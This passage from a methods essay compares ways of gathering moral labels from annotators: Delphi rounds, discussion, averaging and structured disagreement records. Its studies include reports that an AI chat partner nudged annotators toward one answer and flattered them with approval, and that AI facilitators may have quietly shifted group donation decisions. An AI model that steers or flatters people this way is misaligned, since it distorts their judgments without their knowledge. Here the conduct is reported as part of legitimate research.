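Most of the experiments tested a reduced version of the procedure, in which students answered general-knowledge questions and saw averages without reasons. Rowe and Wright argue that this version doesn't fairly represent Delphi. A full Delphi might do better than the tally suggests. But so might a real committee, whose members care about the result and know whose opinion to trust on what, since the experiments mostly used simplified discussion groups too.

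### Whether to show reasons or averages

An experiment that Rowe and Wright published in 1996 is more useful than the tallies for a team designing its own rounds. They asked people to make forecasts and then revise them. Before revising, some people saw nothing new, some saw the group's means and medians, and some read other members' reasons without any averages. The people who read reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer, which was not the case in the other two conditions. Accuracy improved most among the people who read reasons.

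Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 forecasts change after people see averages, and that 20 improve and 20 get worse, so the changes cancel out. Suppose also that only 20 of every 100 change after people read reasons, but 14 improve and 6 get worse, a net gain of 8. A team that judged feedback by how many forecasts it changed would choose the averages, even though the reasons led to more net improvement.

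Rowe and Wright conclude that informational influence changes fewer minds than normative influence, but does so more usefully. Their conclusion can't fully explain the results, because people who saw nothing new had no group to conform to, yet they also changed their forecasts more readily than people who read reasons. Reading reasons may have kept people from making changes they would otherwise have made.

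Results from other experiments are less clear. At RAND, Dalkey asked people whose answers fell outside the quartiles to write down their reasons, then gave the group a summary of those reasons with the median and quartiles. Accuracy improved no more than in a control group that received only the statistics. Perhaps people who can see the median pay little attention to the reasons. But Rowe and Wright also cite a 1974 study by Best that found some benefit from adding reasons to averages, so it remains unclear whether a project should hide the averages.

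In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about coming events, such as whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory. After answering and giving a reason, each person read 6 to 18 other answers with reasons, two thirds of which contradicted their own. No more than about one answer in ten changed, and the changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced. On one question, clearly more people switched to the wrong answer than to the right one.

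People who judged strangers' characters in front of three peers reversed themselves 43% of the time, and people in Bolger and colleagues' experiment held out against a majority much more often. But the tasks were very different, and Bolger and colleagues had no condition in which people saw the majority's answers without reasons. The reasons may therefore have protected people from conformity, or people may just not change yes-or-no forecasts easily. A scale from 0 to 10 would have let them move part of the way.

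The other answers came from 30 people who had taken part earlier, so each new participant could count as a whole group. Bolger and colleagues estimate that comparing real panels of five and nine people would take 840 participants, while using stored answers would take only 120. A labelling project could also use stored answers to test different kinds of feedback with fewer people.

A team collecting moral labels could count how many ratings changed after annotators read reasons but, unlike Rowe and Wright, could not count how many changed for the better. If reading reasons produced less convergence than seeing averages, the team might easily conclude that the reasons had failed.

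### Who changes and who holds firm

Anonymous rounds can improve factual answers even if nobody learns a new fact. Dalkey found that people who kept their first answer ("holdouts") tended to be more accurate than people who changed theirs ("swingers"). Rowe and Wright found a similar pattern in 1996. In the chat experiment by Gürçay and colleagues, each group's most accurate member changed their answer less than the others did on 75% of the questions, and its least accurate member changed theirs more on all of them.

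Let h be the share of a panel who hold firm, and let M_H and M_S be the average first ratings of the holdouts and the swingers. If the swingers move a fraction k of the way towards the panel's average, then

shift in the panel's average = k × h × (1 − h) × (M_H − M_S)

The formula holds because the swingers' average starts h × (M_H − M_S) away from the panel's, they close a fraction k of that gap, and they make up 1 − h of the panel. The panel's average therefore always moves towards the holdouts. This usually helps on a factual question, because the holdouts tend to know more.

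The mean would also move towards the holdouts on a moral item, where nobody can check whether they are better judges. If the five annotators start at 3, 6, 6, 7 and 8, and everyone except the annotator at 3 moves halfway to the mean of 6.0, the mean falls to 5.7. If only the annotator at 8 holds firm, it rises to 6.2. People with strong moral convictions tend to conform less, so even an anonymous Delphi panel may drift towards its most committed members, much as a discussion group might.

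Dalkey also found that feedback made agreement a less reliable sign of accuracy. In the first round, the average error grew in proportion to the spread of the answers. After feedback, answers with the same spread had larger errors than before, because the students had moved towards one another faster than towards the truth. Agreement within a panel is therefore a poor measure of quality after its members have had contact, even if the contact was anonymous.

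### The case for conversation

Rowe and Wright expected estimate-talk-estimate to work better than Delphi because people can question one another and explain themselves between their private ratings. But estimate-talk-estimate was more accurate in only two of six comparisons, Delphi was more accurate in one, and the other three showed no notable difference. Rowe and Wright suspect that eloquent members may gain too much influence when people talk, but they prefer Delphi mainly because it is cheaper and easier to organize.

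Both procedures may improve on working alone. The groups in the experiment by Gürçay and colleagues used estimate-talk-estimate, making private estimates before and after a typed chat. When asked what percentage of US land Texas occupies, people in one of the two chat conditions reduced their median error from 4.9 to 2.9 percentage points, while people who answered twice alone remained about 7 points off. But the people in the chats could also see a table of everyone's estimates and confidence. No condition had the table without the chat, so it is hard to know how much the conversation itself contributed. Paying people for the group's accuracy rather than their own made no consistent difference.

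A much larger experiment makes a stronger case for discussion. Stafford describes it in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*. The Buenos Aires laboratory that also studied the three-person moral debates published the study in 2018. About 5,000 people at a live event estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They answered alone, then had a minute to agree on an answer in groups of five. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) cite three later papers that replicated the result.

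The method depends on several groups that do not talk to one another. At the live event, discussion brought the answers within each group closer together but moved the groups further apart. Averaging the groups' answers cancelled some of their separate errors.

Stafford also reports a 2025 study by the laboratory on how groups improve their estimates. In one experiment, 240 people discussed estimation questions in online chat rooms. Half the groups learned to share their numbers. The other half learned to break the question into parts, for example by estimating how many storeys would match the Eiffel Tower and how high each storey is. The groups that broke questions into parts did better by a modest 0.26 standard deviations, and people who used the same method alone benefited less. Stafford points out that 30 groups in each condition is not many. RAND's discussion groups had also looked for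 several ways to work out each answer, but they did not do better than the anonymous rounds.

A labelling panel could break the question about the car into parts too. It could ask how likely the father is to crash, whether he would have agreed to the plan before he became ill, and what else his daughter could try. Discussion might well improve the panel's estimate of the crash risk. Even with accurate answers to all three questions, though, the panel would still have to decide how much deception a given reduction in danger can justify before it could choose a label.

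Recent evidence on questions of value is less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people to help divide $7,200 among nine charities. In groups of three, they divided a budget privately, chatted by text for five minutes, then divided it privately again. An AI facilitator joined some of the chats. Every group had an incentive to agree, because closer agreement gave it more say over the real donations. Even so, in the larger of the paper's two studies, groups with a facilitator did not agree significantly more than groups without one.

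People nevertheless preferred the chats with a facilitator, most often because those chats felt more inclusive, even though participation was no more equal. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Parisi and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and some of the shifts could be due to chance. If the facilitators did influence the results, people can be happy with a process that is quietly changing their decision. A Delphi facilitator who summarizes annotators' reasons could influence their labels in a similar way.

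### Testing labels without an answer key

These results are hard to carry over from facts to forecasts. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, gave predictions to eight groups of about 20 people and found that Delphi worked at least as well as it had on general knowledge. But one of the studies that Rowe and Wright reviewed found that Delphi beat discussion on general knowledge and lost to it on forecasts. Carrying the results over to moral labels is harder still, because moral labels have no later outcome to check them against, as forecasts do.

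Dalkey suggested three tests for value judgments that have no known answer. If a group is estimating something real, its answers should cluster, they should converge after feedback, and similar groups should reach similar answers. For moral labels, agreement between separate groups is the more promising test. The first two are poor tests because annotators may split into two camps after thinking carefully, and they may converge because they conform.

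Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, had two groups of students at the University of California, Los Angeles list and rate the values that matter in higher education and in the quality of life. The groups' ratings correlated highly and converged about as much as ratings of factual questions. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi suits questions of value. But students at one university may already share many values. Agreeing that honesty and safety both matter is also easier than agreeing on what to do about the car, where the two conflict.

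The wording of the question may also affect convergence. Dalkey mentions some evidence that people converge very little when they are only saying how they feel about a question. Annotators may therefore converge less when asked "How acceptable do you find this?" than when asked "How acceptable is this?", even with the same feedback.

To compare separate panels, a project needs to know how much they would differ by chance. If individual first ratings of an item have a variance of 4, the averages of randomly chosen panels of five should have a variance of 4/5, or 0.8. If the variance between panels is 1.6 after discussion, the label depends more on which panel got the item than it did before. If the variance is 0.4, the panels have become more alike, perhaps because they all noticed the same sentence or because one facilitator wrote all the summaries. Different panels should therefore have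 different facilitators. Panels from one recruitment pool can also agree closely with each other and still differ from people outside it.

Collecting ratings again weeks later shows whether a change lasts. Dalkey warns that people may repeat an answer only because they remember it, so the project should mix the item with many others and change its incidental details. It also needs a control group of annotators who had no contact with one another, since moral ratings often change within a week anyway. If discussion raises a panel's mean by 0.8 points more than the control group's, and the difference is 0.4 three weeks later, half of the effect has lasted. A lasting effect is evidence that annotators weren't only being polite, but it could still come from a misleading argument that they found memorable.

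A good procedure should also give roughly the same label whoever speaks first. The project could give one item to many panels and choose at random whether the annotator with the lowest or the highest private rating opens the discussion. The average difference in labels between the two groups of panels measures the first speaker's influence. A Delphi panel has no first speaker, but people may pay more attention to the comment at the top of the list, so the project should shuffle the comments and check whether their order changes the label. Averaging independent ratings passes this test automatically, even if the annotators misunderstood the item.

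If annotators have learned something from a discussion, they should be able to use it on new items. A panel persuaded by the danger to pedestrians should weigh that danger when the father has failing eyesight, but not when he only wants to keep an old car in his garage. The annotators should rate these new items alone, and the project should compare each annotator with people from other panels, because colleagues who have talked may have learned to predict one another. The pairs who labelled posts from Myanmar agreed more in later cycles, but the reported figures compare each annotator only with their own partner.

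In one of Dalkey's experiments, students learned the correct answer after each of 20 questions. Their individual first estimates improved as they went on, but the group's median did not. A project that tracks only group labels could miss this kind of learning.

Finally, the project could privately ask an annotator who still disagrees with a label to state the majority's best reason. It could also ask her whether the others understood her own reason and whether she could accept the label as the project's standard. If she can state the majority's reason and answers yes to both questions, she has probably had a fair hearing. General satisfaction would be a much weaker test, because people in the charity experiment liked the facilitated chats even though they didn't gain a more equal say. The project should also try to reach dissenters who left early, since they may be the least satisfied.

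These tests can expose labels that depend on chance, on the facilitator or on a dominant colleague, but none of them can detect a moral mistake that everyone shares. Separate panels could all make the same mistake, stick to it for years and apply it consistently to new cases. Researchers could check how well the tests work by using factual questions to see whether the procedures that pass are also the most accurate.

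Some claims made in a moral discussion are factual and can be checked. A project could give one annotator in each panel a true and relevant claim, such as one about a law on disabling vehicles, and give another annotator a plausible false claim. It could then check which claim spreads, and tell the panel the truth afterwards. A procedure that spreads false claims as readily as true ones is unlikely to produce good moral labels, even if it increases agreement.

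### The protocols side by side

In the table, "measured" means an experiment or project recorded the result, though not always on moral items. "Inferred" means the result follows from how the protocol works or from related evidence.

| | Independent ratings, averaged | Free discussion to a group label | Estimate-talk-estimate | Delphi procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on factual questions | Measured: better than most individuals | Measured: usually behind Delphi in a few small studies, but averaging several debates beat a large crowd | Measured: better than answering twice alone, mixed against Delphi | Measured: often somewhat better than averaging |
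| Agreement between separate groups on values | Inferred: improves with panel size | Measured: jury awards became more erratic | Measured: private ratings spread further apart across the audience in three of four moral cases | Measured: high between two student groups |
| Stability over time | Measured: 49% of ratings of hard dilemmas changed in about a week | Inferred: poor if members privately reject the label | Inferred: better, because final ratings are private | Inferred: better, because final ratings are private |
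| Same label whoever speaks first | Inferred: yes, because nobody speaks | Inferred: often not | Inferred: only the first ratings are safe | Inferred: yes, if the order of comments has no effect |
| Transfer to new items | Inferred: little, because annotators get no new reasons | Measured only within pairs who had talked: agreement rose | Inferred: possible if people exchange reasons | Inferred: possible if people read reasons |
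| Dissenters' acceptance | Inferred: uncertain, because nobody answers their objections | Inferred: low if they gave way under pressure | Measured for participants in general: they preferred chats with an AI facilitator | Inferred from one researcher's experience: higher than after direct discussion |
| Cost | Inferred: lowest | Inferred: high, because everyone must meet at once | Inferred: high, with two extra private ratings | Inferred: several rounds and a facilitator, but no meeting |
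| Dropout | Inferred: low, with one short task | Inferred: low in a single session | Measured: 26% of groups unusable in a text discussion with stages an hour apart | Measured: 21% of AI risk experts missed at least one of three rounds |

The entries in a row come from different tasks and people, so they can't be used to rank the protocols. For example, the jury awards had no upper limit, whereas the UCLA students rated lists of values. The dropout figures aren't comparable either, because one is a share of groups and the other is a share of people.

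Cost can matter more than any of the differences in accuracy. Imagine that rating an item alone takes one minute, and that rating it, discussing it and rating it again takes twelve. A discussion panel of five then uses 60 minutes of annotators' time, which could have paid for 60 independent ratings. The expected squared error of an average is

expected squared error = bias² + variance

where bias is the part of the error that everyone shares. If individual ratings have a variance of 4, the average of 60 independent ratings has a variance of 0.07. If the five annotators' ratings have a correlation of 0.3 after their discussion, their average has a variance of 1.76. Discussion would have to reduce the squared bias by 1.69 to make up the difference. Even if it removed the bias completely, the independent ratings would need to be wrong by at least 1.3 points, in the same direction, before the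 discussion was worth its cost.

Errors that large are possible if most annotators misread an item or a rule. A misread rule affects many items, so the project may not need to discuss them all. At 60 minutes per panel, discussing 1,000 items would take 1,000 hours of annotators' time. Discussing ten would take ten hours, and annotators could then label the other 990 alone. This would work only if what they learned carried over to new items, so the project should compare their later private labels with those of annotators who had no discussion.

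## What a discussed label should record about disagreement

Some annotators will still disagree after a discussion or several Delphi rounds. The project then has to decide whether to store a single settled label or treat the disagreement as data and keep everyone's answers.

### One answer or the whole spread

A model must either answer the woman whose father keeps driving or decline, just as a moderator must either remove a post or leave it up. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) accept that some AI systems can learn from unresolved disagreement, but argue that people making a decision often need to reduce it first. A settled label also gives users a standard they can predict and challenge. And some disagreement is just error, as when an annotator overlooks a sentence.

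A merged label can favour some groups of annotators over others. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how well each annotator agreed with the majority label in a data set on whether texts were positive or negative. The average kappa was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The gap was statistically significant but small, about a fifth of the standard deviation within each group. They found no significant gap between men and women or between political groups. The gaps might be larger or smaller for moral items, but even a small one would be a problem if it favoured the same group across a whole data set.

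Merging can also erase a view almost completely. Suppose 15% of annotators recognize a phrase as a slur and the rest see nothing wrong with it. Those who recognize it will form a majority in only 2.7% of randomly chosen panels of five, so nearly every panel will label the phrase harmless. The label distribution would show that about 15% of annotators objected, but not whether the same people objected each time, which is why Prabhakaran and colleagues want projects to release each annotator's labels under an anonymous code.

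A project can keep the distribution and still act on one answer. Suppose a developer gives each objection the weight of k approvals, so that the model answers only if

number of approvals > k × number of objections

Four of the five annotators rated the reply above the midpoint and one rated it below, so the model answers if k is less than 4. One developer might set k to 2 for a general chatbot, and another might set it to 5 for a service used by vulnerable people. They would reach opposite decisions from the same ratings, and neither could apply the rule if the label were only "acceptable".

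Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers*, propose a similar compromise for social media and are testing parts of it on political posts in India. Annotators choose whether each post should be removed, shown to fewer people, left alone or shown to more people. A classifier learns to predict how annotators would divide among these actions. Platforms could then moderate more leniently when disagreement is high, which would let active debates continue. Legal requirements to remove a post override the annotators' choices.

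But leniency is itself a moral choice. If half the annotators recognize a coded threat and the other half have never heard the phrase, a lenient platform leaves the threat up. With AI models, it isn't clear which option is lenient. Refusing to help the woman avoids deceiving her father but may leave pedestrians in danger.

### Separating unclear items from disputed ones

Annotators may give different ratings because they can't tell what an item means, or because they understand it and still disagree. To tell these cases apart, Chen and Zhang's Judgment Sieve procedure has each annotator mark the range of ratings she would accept instead of a single rating. Wide ranges indicate that the item is ambiguous, and ranges in different places indicate that people disagree.

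An item's ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges, as a share of the scale. For disagreement, let wⱼ be the width of annotator j's range and oᵢⱼ the share of annotator i's range that falls inside it. If j's range were in a random place, it would cover about wⱼ of i's range. Annotator i's agreement with her colleagues is therefore

agreementᵢ = sum over all colleagues j of (oᵢⱼ − wⱼ)

The disagreement score is the average of these values across annotators, with the sign reversed. Here are the scores for some invented pairs of annotators on a scale from 0 to 10:

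| The two ranges | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2–8 and 2–8 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 2–4 and 2–4 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 2–4 and 6–8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1–2 and 9–10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two annotators in the last row hold firm and opposite views, but their disagreement score is lower than that of the pair above them. When ranges don't overlap, the score depends only on how wide they are, not on how far apart they are. A project that used this score to find disputed moral items could miss some of the sharpest disputes.

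Under the procedure, the most ambiguous items get more context, and the most disputed of the rest go to discussion. Chen and Zhang tested both remedies by having crowdworkers rate the toxicity of 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Five workers rated each comment on its own, five others rated it with the comment it replied to, and another five rated it with extra guidelines.

The guidelines came from separate workers, who discussed their disagreements by text chat in groups of two or three. A group could leave the chat only after proposing a guideline to prevent similar disagreements. The researchers removed duplicates and added five guidelines to the instructions. One was that statements about policies, as opposed to people, are not toxic.

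Disagreement about the most disputed tenth of the comments was 11.2% lower under the guidelines. That tenth was only five comments, and some of the drop would probably have happened without the guidelines, because disagreement about highly disputed items tends to fall anyway. The raters who saw context instead of guidelines provide a partial check on this, since they did not disagree significantly less about those comments. Across all 50 comments, the guidelines did not reduce disagreement.

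Adding context to every comment made the comments less ambiguous but raised disagreement by 3.54%. The rise was not statistically significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.026). If the rise is real, it may not be a bad sign. Chen and Zhang suggest that once people know what a comment is replying to, they may discover they disagree about what counts as toxic.

Discussion changed the guidelines, and new annotators who had no part in writing them did the rating. The 11.2% fall therefore doesn't show that discussion changed anyone's mind. Suppose one of these annotators thinks it is toxic to propose banning a religious group from voting. Under the guideline on policies, she has to rate the proposal as harmless. Her ratings would agree better with her colleagues', but nobody could tell from the data that she objected. A label should therefore come with the version of the guidelines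 that the annotator followed and a note of who wrote them.

### A language model as discussion partner

Live discussion is expensive, so some researchers have replaced the other annotators with a language model. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) had 133 people label one text from each of Schaekermann and colleagues' two tasks, one on sarcasm and the other a yes-or-no task on where people had lived or died. Each person then explained both labels in a chat with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model since replaced by much stronger ones, and labelled the texts again. The researchers had told the model to question people's reasoning without taking sides.

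They compared the results with those of the live discussions from 2018:

| | Chat with the model | Live discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm labels that changed | 6.2% | 11.4% |
| Place labels that changed | 23.9% | 7.6% |
| Accuracy of place labels, before and after | 53.5% and 64.8% | 47.2% and 48.9% |
| Labels given with high confidence, before and after | 57.5% and 85.3% | 65.7% and 66.4% |

Chance could explain the difference on sarcasm, and the comparisons in the other rows are unfair. Khadar and colleagues did not run live discussions of their own, and the older data include labels for texts that had caused too little disagreement to need a discussion, so people had little reason to change those labels.

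Much of the rise in accuracy could also have come from a general push towards "no", without any better reasoning. The rise rests on 71 labels, of which 38 were correct before the chat and 46 after it. People gave nine more correct "no" answers and one fewer correct "yes". Answering "no" every time would have got 45 right.

The model sometimes pushed people that way. It told some of them that a sentence had to state the relationship explicitly, when an implied one was enough, and it told one person outright that "no" was the more accurate label. Khadar and colleagues report that such mistakes were rare and that the model more often corrected people's misunderstandings. The model may also have raised people's confidence just by agreeing with them. Its most common type of message approved the person's label, and one participant called the chat "an echo chamber".

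The researchers could find these problems because they had the chat logs and, for some sentences, the right answers. A project collecting moral labels would have only the logs. If one model questions every annotator, any lean towards caution could affect all the ratings, as a slanted briefing would. The project should keep the logs and record which model and instructions it used.

### Choosing differently together

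In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) describes six annotators who labelled social media posts for anti-autistic speech. They labelled alone over several rounds, discussed their disagreements after each, and finally met by video to relabel sentences in pairs.

Working alone, the annotators tended to want finely graded labels, but as a group they preferred a simple choice between anti-autistic and not. In the third round, half of them labelled certain sentences ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) but not specifically anti-autistic. In the group session, they labelled all of these sentences explicitly anti-autistic. They also felt less confident calling a sentence "not ableist" in front of others, and chose "unrelated" instead.

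This could be normative influence, since few people want to say they see nothing wrong with a sentence that offends a colleague. But the annotators also learned from one another. After discussing how the word "atypical" treats non-autistic people as the norm, they moved one sentence from "implicitly ableist" to "explicitly ableist". Rizvi had also simplified the set of labels between the third round and the group session, which may explain part of the difference. With six people and no control group, the study can't separate these causes.

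The switch to "unrelated" could affect a model trained on the labels. Rizvi cites research in which a system for detecting toxic language scored "I am a person with mental illnesses" as seven times more toxic than "I am a person". To avoid such mistakes, developers need training data that includes harmless sentences about disability. If annotators working in a group label those sentences "unrelated", and the developer discards unrelated items, the training data will lose them.

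One annotator asked to be able to change earlier labels. A project could allow this by adding the new label with a date and keeping the old one. If it overwrites the old label, nobody can later tell what the annotator thought before the discussion.

### A record for one item

Suppose the five annotators discuss the reply about the father's car, agree to report a 7, and privately rate the reply again the next day. A useful record of the item might look like this:

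| Annotator | First private rating | Reason | What they saw before rating again | Later private rating | "Irresolvable"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | It deceives him about his own car | The whole discussion | 4 | Yes, because of values |
| B | 6 | The doctor should speak to him first | The whole discussion | 6 | No |
| C | 6 | Probably legal, but unkind | Everything except A's objection | 6 | No |
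| D | 7 | Pedestrians never agreed to the risk | The whole discussion | 7 | No |
| E | 8 | He could kill someone | The whole discussion | 8 | No |

The project would also store the group label of 7, the exact question, the version of the guidelines, the order in which people spoke and the name of any facilitator or AI model that took part.

A later user can see from the two sets of private ratings that the variance fell from 2.8 to 1.76 only because A moved by a point. Similar records from annotators who rated twice alone, with "nothing" in the column for what they saw, would help show whether the discussion caused that move. The user can also compare the group label of 7 with the later private mean of 6.2 to check whether annotators consented publicly without agreeing privately.

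C never heard A's objection, but without the column for what people saw, C's unchanged 6 would suggest that C had considered the objection and rejected it. The column would also let a user compare panels that had different facilitators or saw different summaries.

Raters' reasons can show whether a dispute is about facts or values. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 5,372 comments collected from people who rated the safety of AI-generated images. One image came from a prompt asking for red paint over a sleeping man. Most raters called it violent, but four called it harmless. Several comments warned that viewers would take the paint for blood, and one pointed out that the description said it was paint. Part of the dispute therefore depended on whether viewers would see the description, a factual question that a project could answer.

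Comments were optional in that study, and a third of the 637 annotators wrote none. Another 90 wrote more than 20 each, together at least 35% of all comments. A project that wants to know why people disagree should therefore ask everyone for a reason, but only after the first rating, because having to think of reasons can make people more sensitive to moral norms.

The label should also record the exact question annotators were asked. Wang and colleagues asked people how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it, and people generally expected more harm to others than to themselves. If a project asked only "How harmful is this?", someone using the labels could not tell whether an annotator had in mind harm to themselves or to others.

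The "irresolvable" flag from the 2018 experiment with crowdworkers is more useful with a reason attached. The project could add context if A had ticked it because the reply was unclear, or rewrite the guidelines if they were unclear. Neither would help with a difference in values. The project should also record when a discussion ended because time ran out, since more time might have resolved the disagreement.

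### What five people can't show

Perhaps A objected because she once cared for a parent with dementia. One carer's rating can't show whether carers in general would object. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for groups of annotators that could explain why ratings of a comment formed two peaks. In two data sets with five or six annotators per comment, the ratings of some comments stayed split however the researchers grouped the annotators. In two others, with at least 70 annotators per comment, they could always find a group whose members did not split, although those comments were also less divisive. They estimate that a project typically needs no more than 20 annotators per item for this kind of analysis.

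Pooling ratings across many items doesn't solve the problem. If women object to one comment and men to another, combining the ratings for both comments will make each group look internally divided. Giving the same item to four panels of five would work better, because the first private ratings would then come from 20 people who had not yet influenced one another.

A full record also makes annotators easier to identify. If the data set notes that one of the five had cared for a parent with dementia, the other four may know who gave the 3. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend publishing annotators' social backgrounds only where a project can do so responsibly. In a later data set of 2,400 sentences about autism, Rizvi kept all three annotators' labels for each sentence but withheld details of their identities. This protects the annotators, but outsiders can't check whether neurodivergent annotators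 judged the sentences differently from the rest. A project could publish the ratings under anonymous codes and let researchers apply to see the backgrounds and chat logs.

### Choices left open for training

A developer could use the record for the father's car in several ways:

| What the developer trains on | Value for this item | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Group label | 7 | Acceptable |
| Mean of first private ratings | 6.0 | Not acceptable |
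| Mean of later private ratings | 6.2 | Not acceptable |
| Majority of later private ratings | 4 of 5 above the midpoint | Acceptable |
| Label distribution | 80% above the midpoint, 20% below | Depends on the weight of an objection |
| Each annotator's ratings separately | 4, 6, 6, 7, 8 | Five predictions, to combine later |
| Only items that nobody called irresolvable | Left out | None |

The first private ratings suit a developer who wants to estimate what a population thinks, if the annotators represent that population. The later private ratings are closer to what people think after hearing objections. The group label makes sense if the panel had the authority to set a policy. Training on each annotator's ratings separately leaves the developer the most choice, and Prabhakaran and colleagues cite research in which a model trained this way lost no significant accuracy and gave better estimates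 of its uncertainty.

The record supports both "acceptable" and "not acceptable", so a developer who chooses a rule after seeing the results can get the label she prefers. She should choose the rule before training and publish it with the data.

The developer could keep the items that someone called irresolvable and use the recorded reasons to train the model to explain the disagreement. The model could then tell the woman that secretly disabling the car would deceive her father, and that other people are at risk while he keeps driving.
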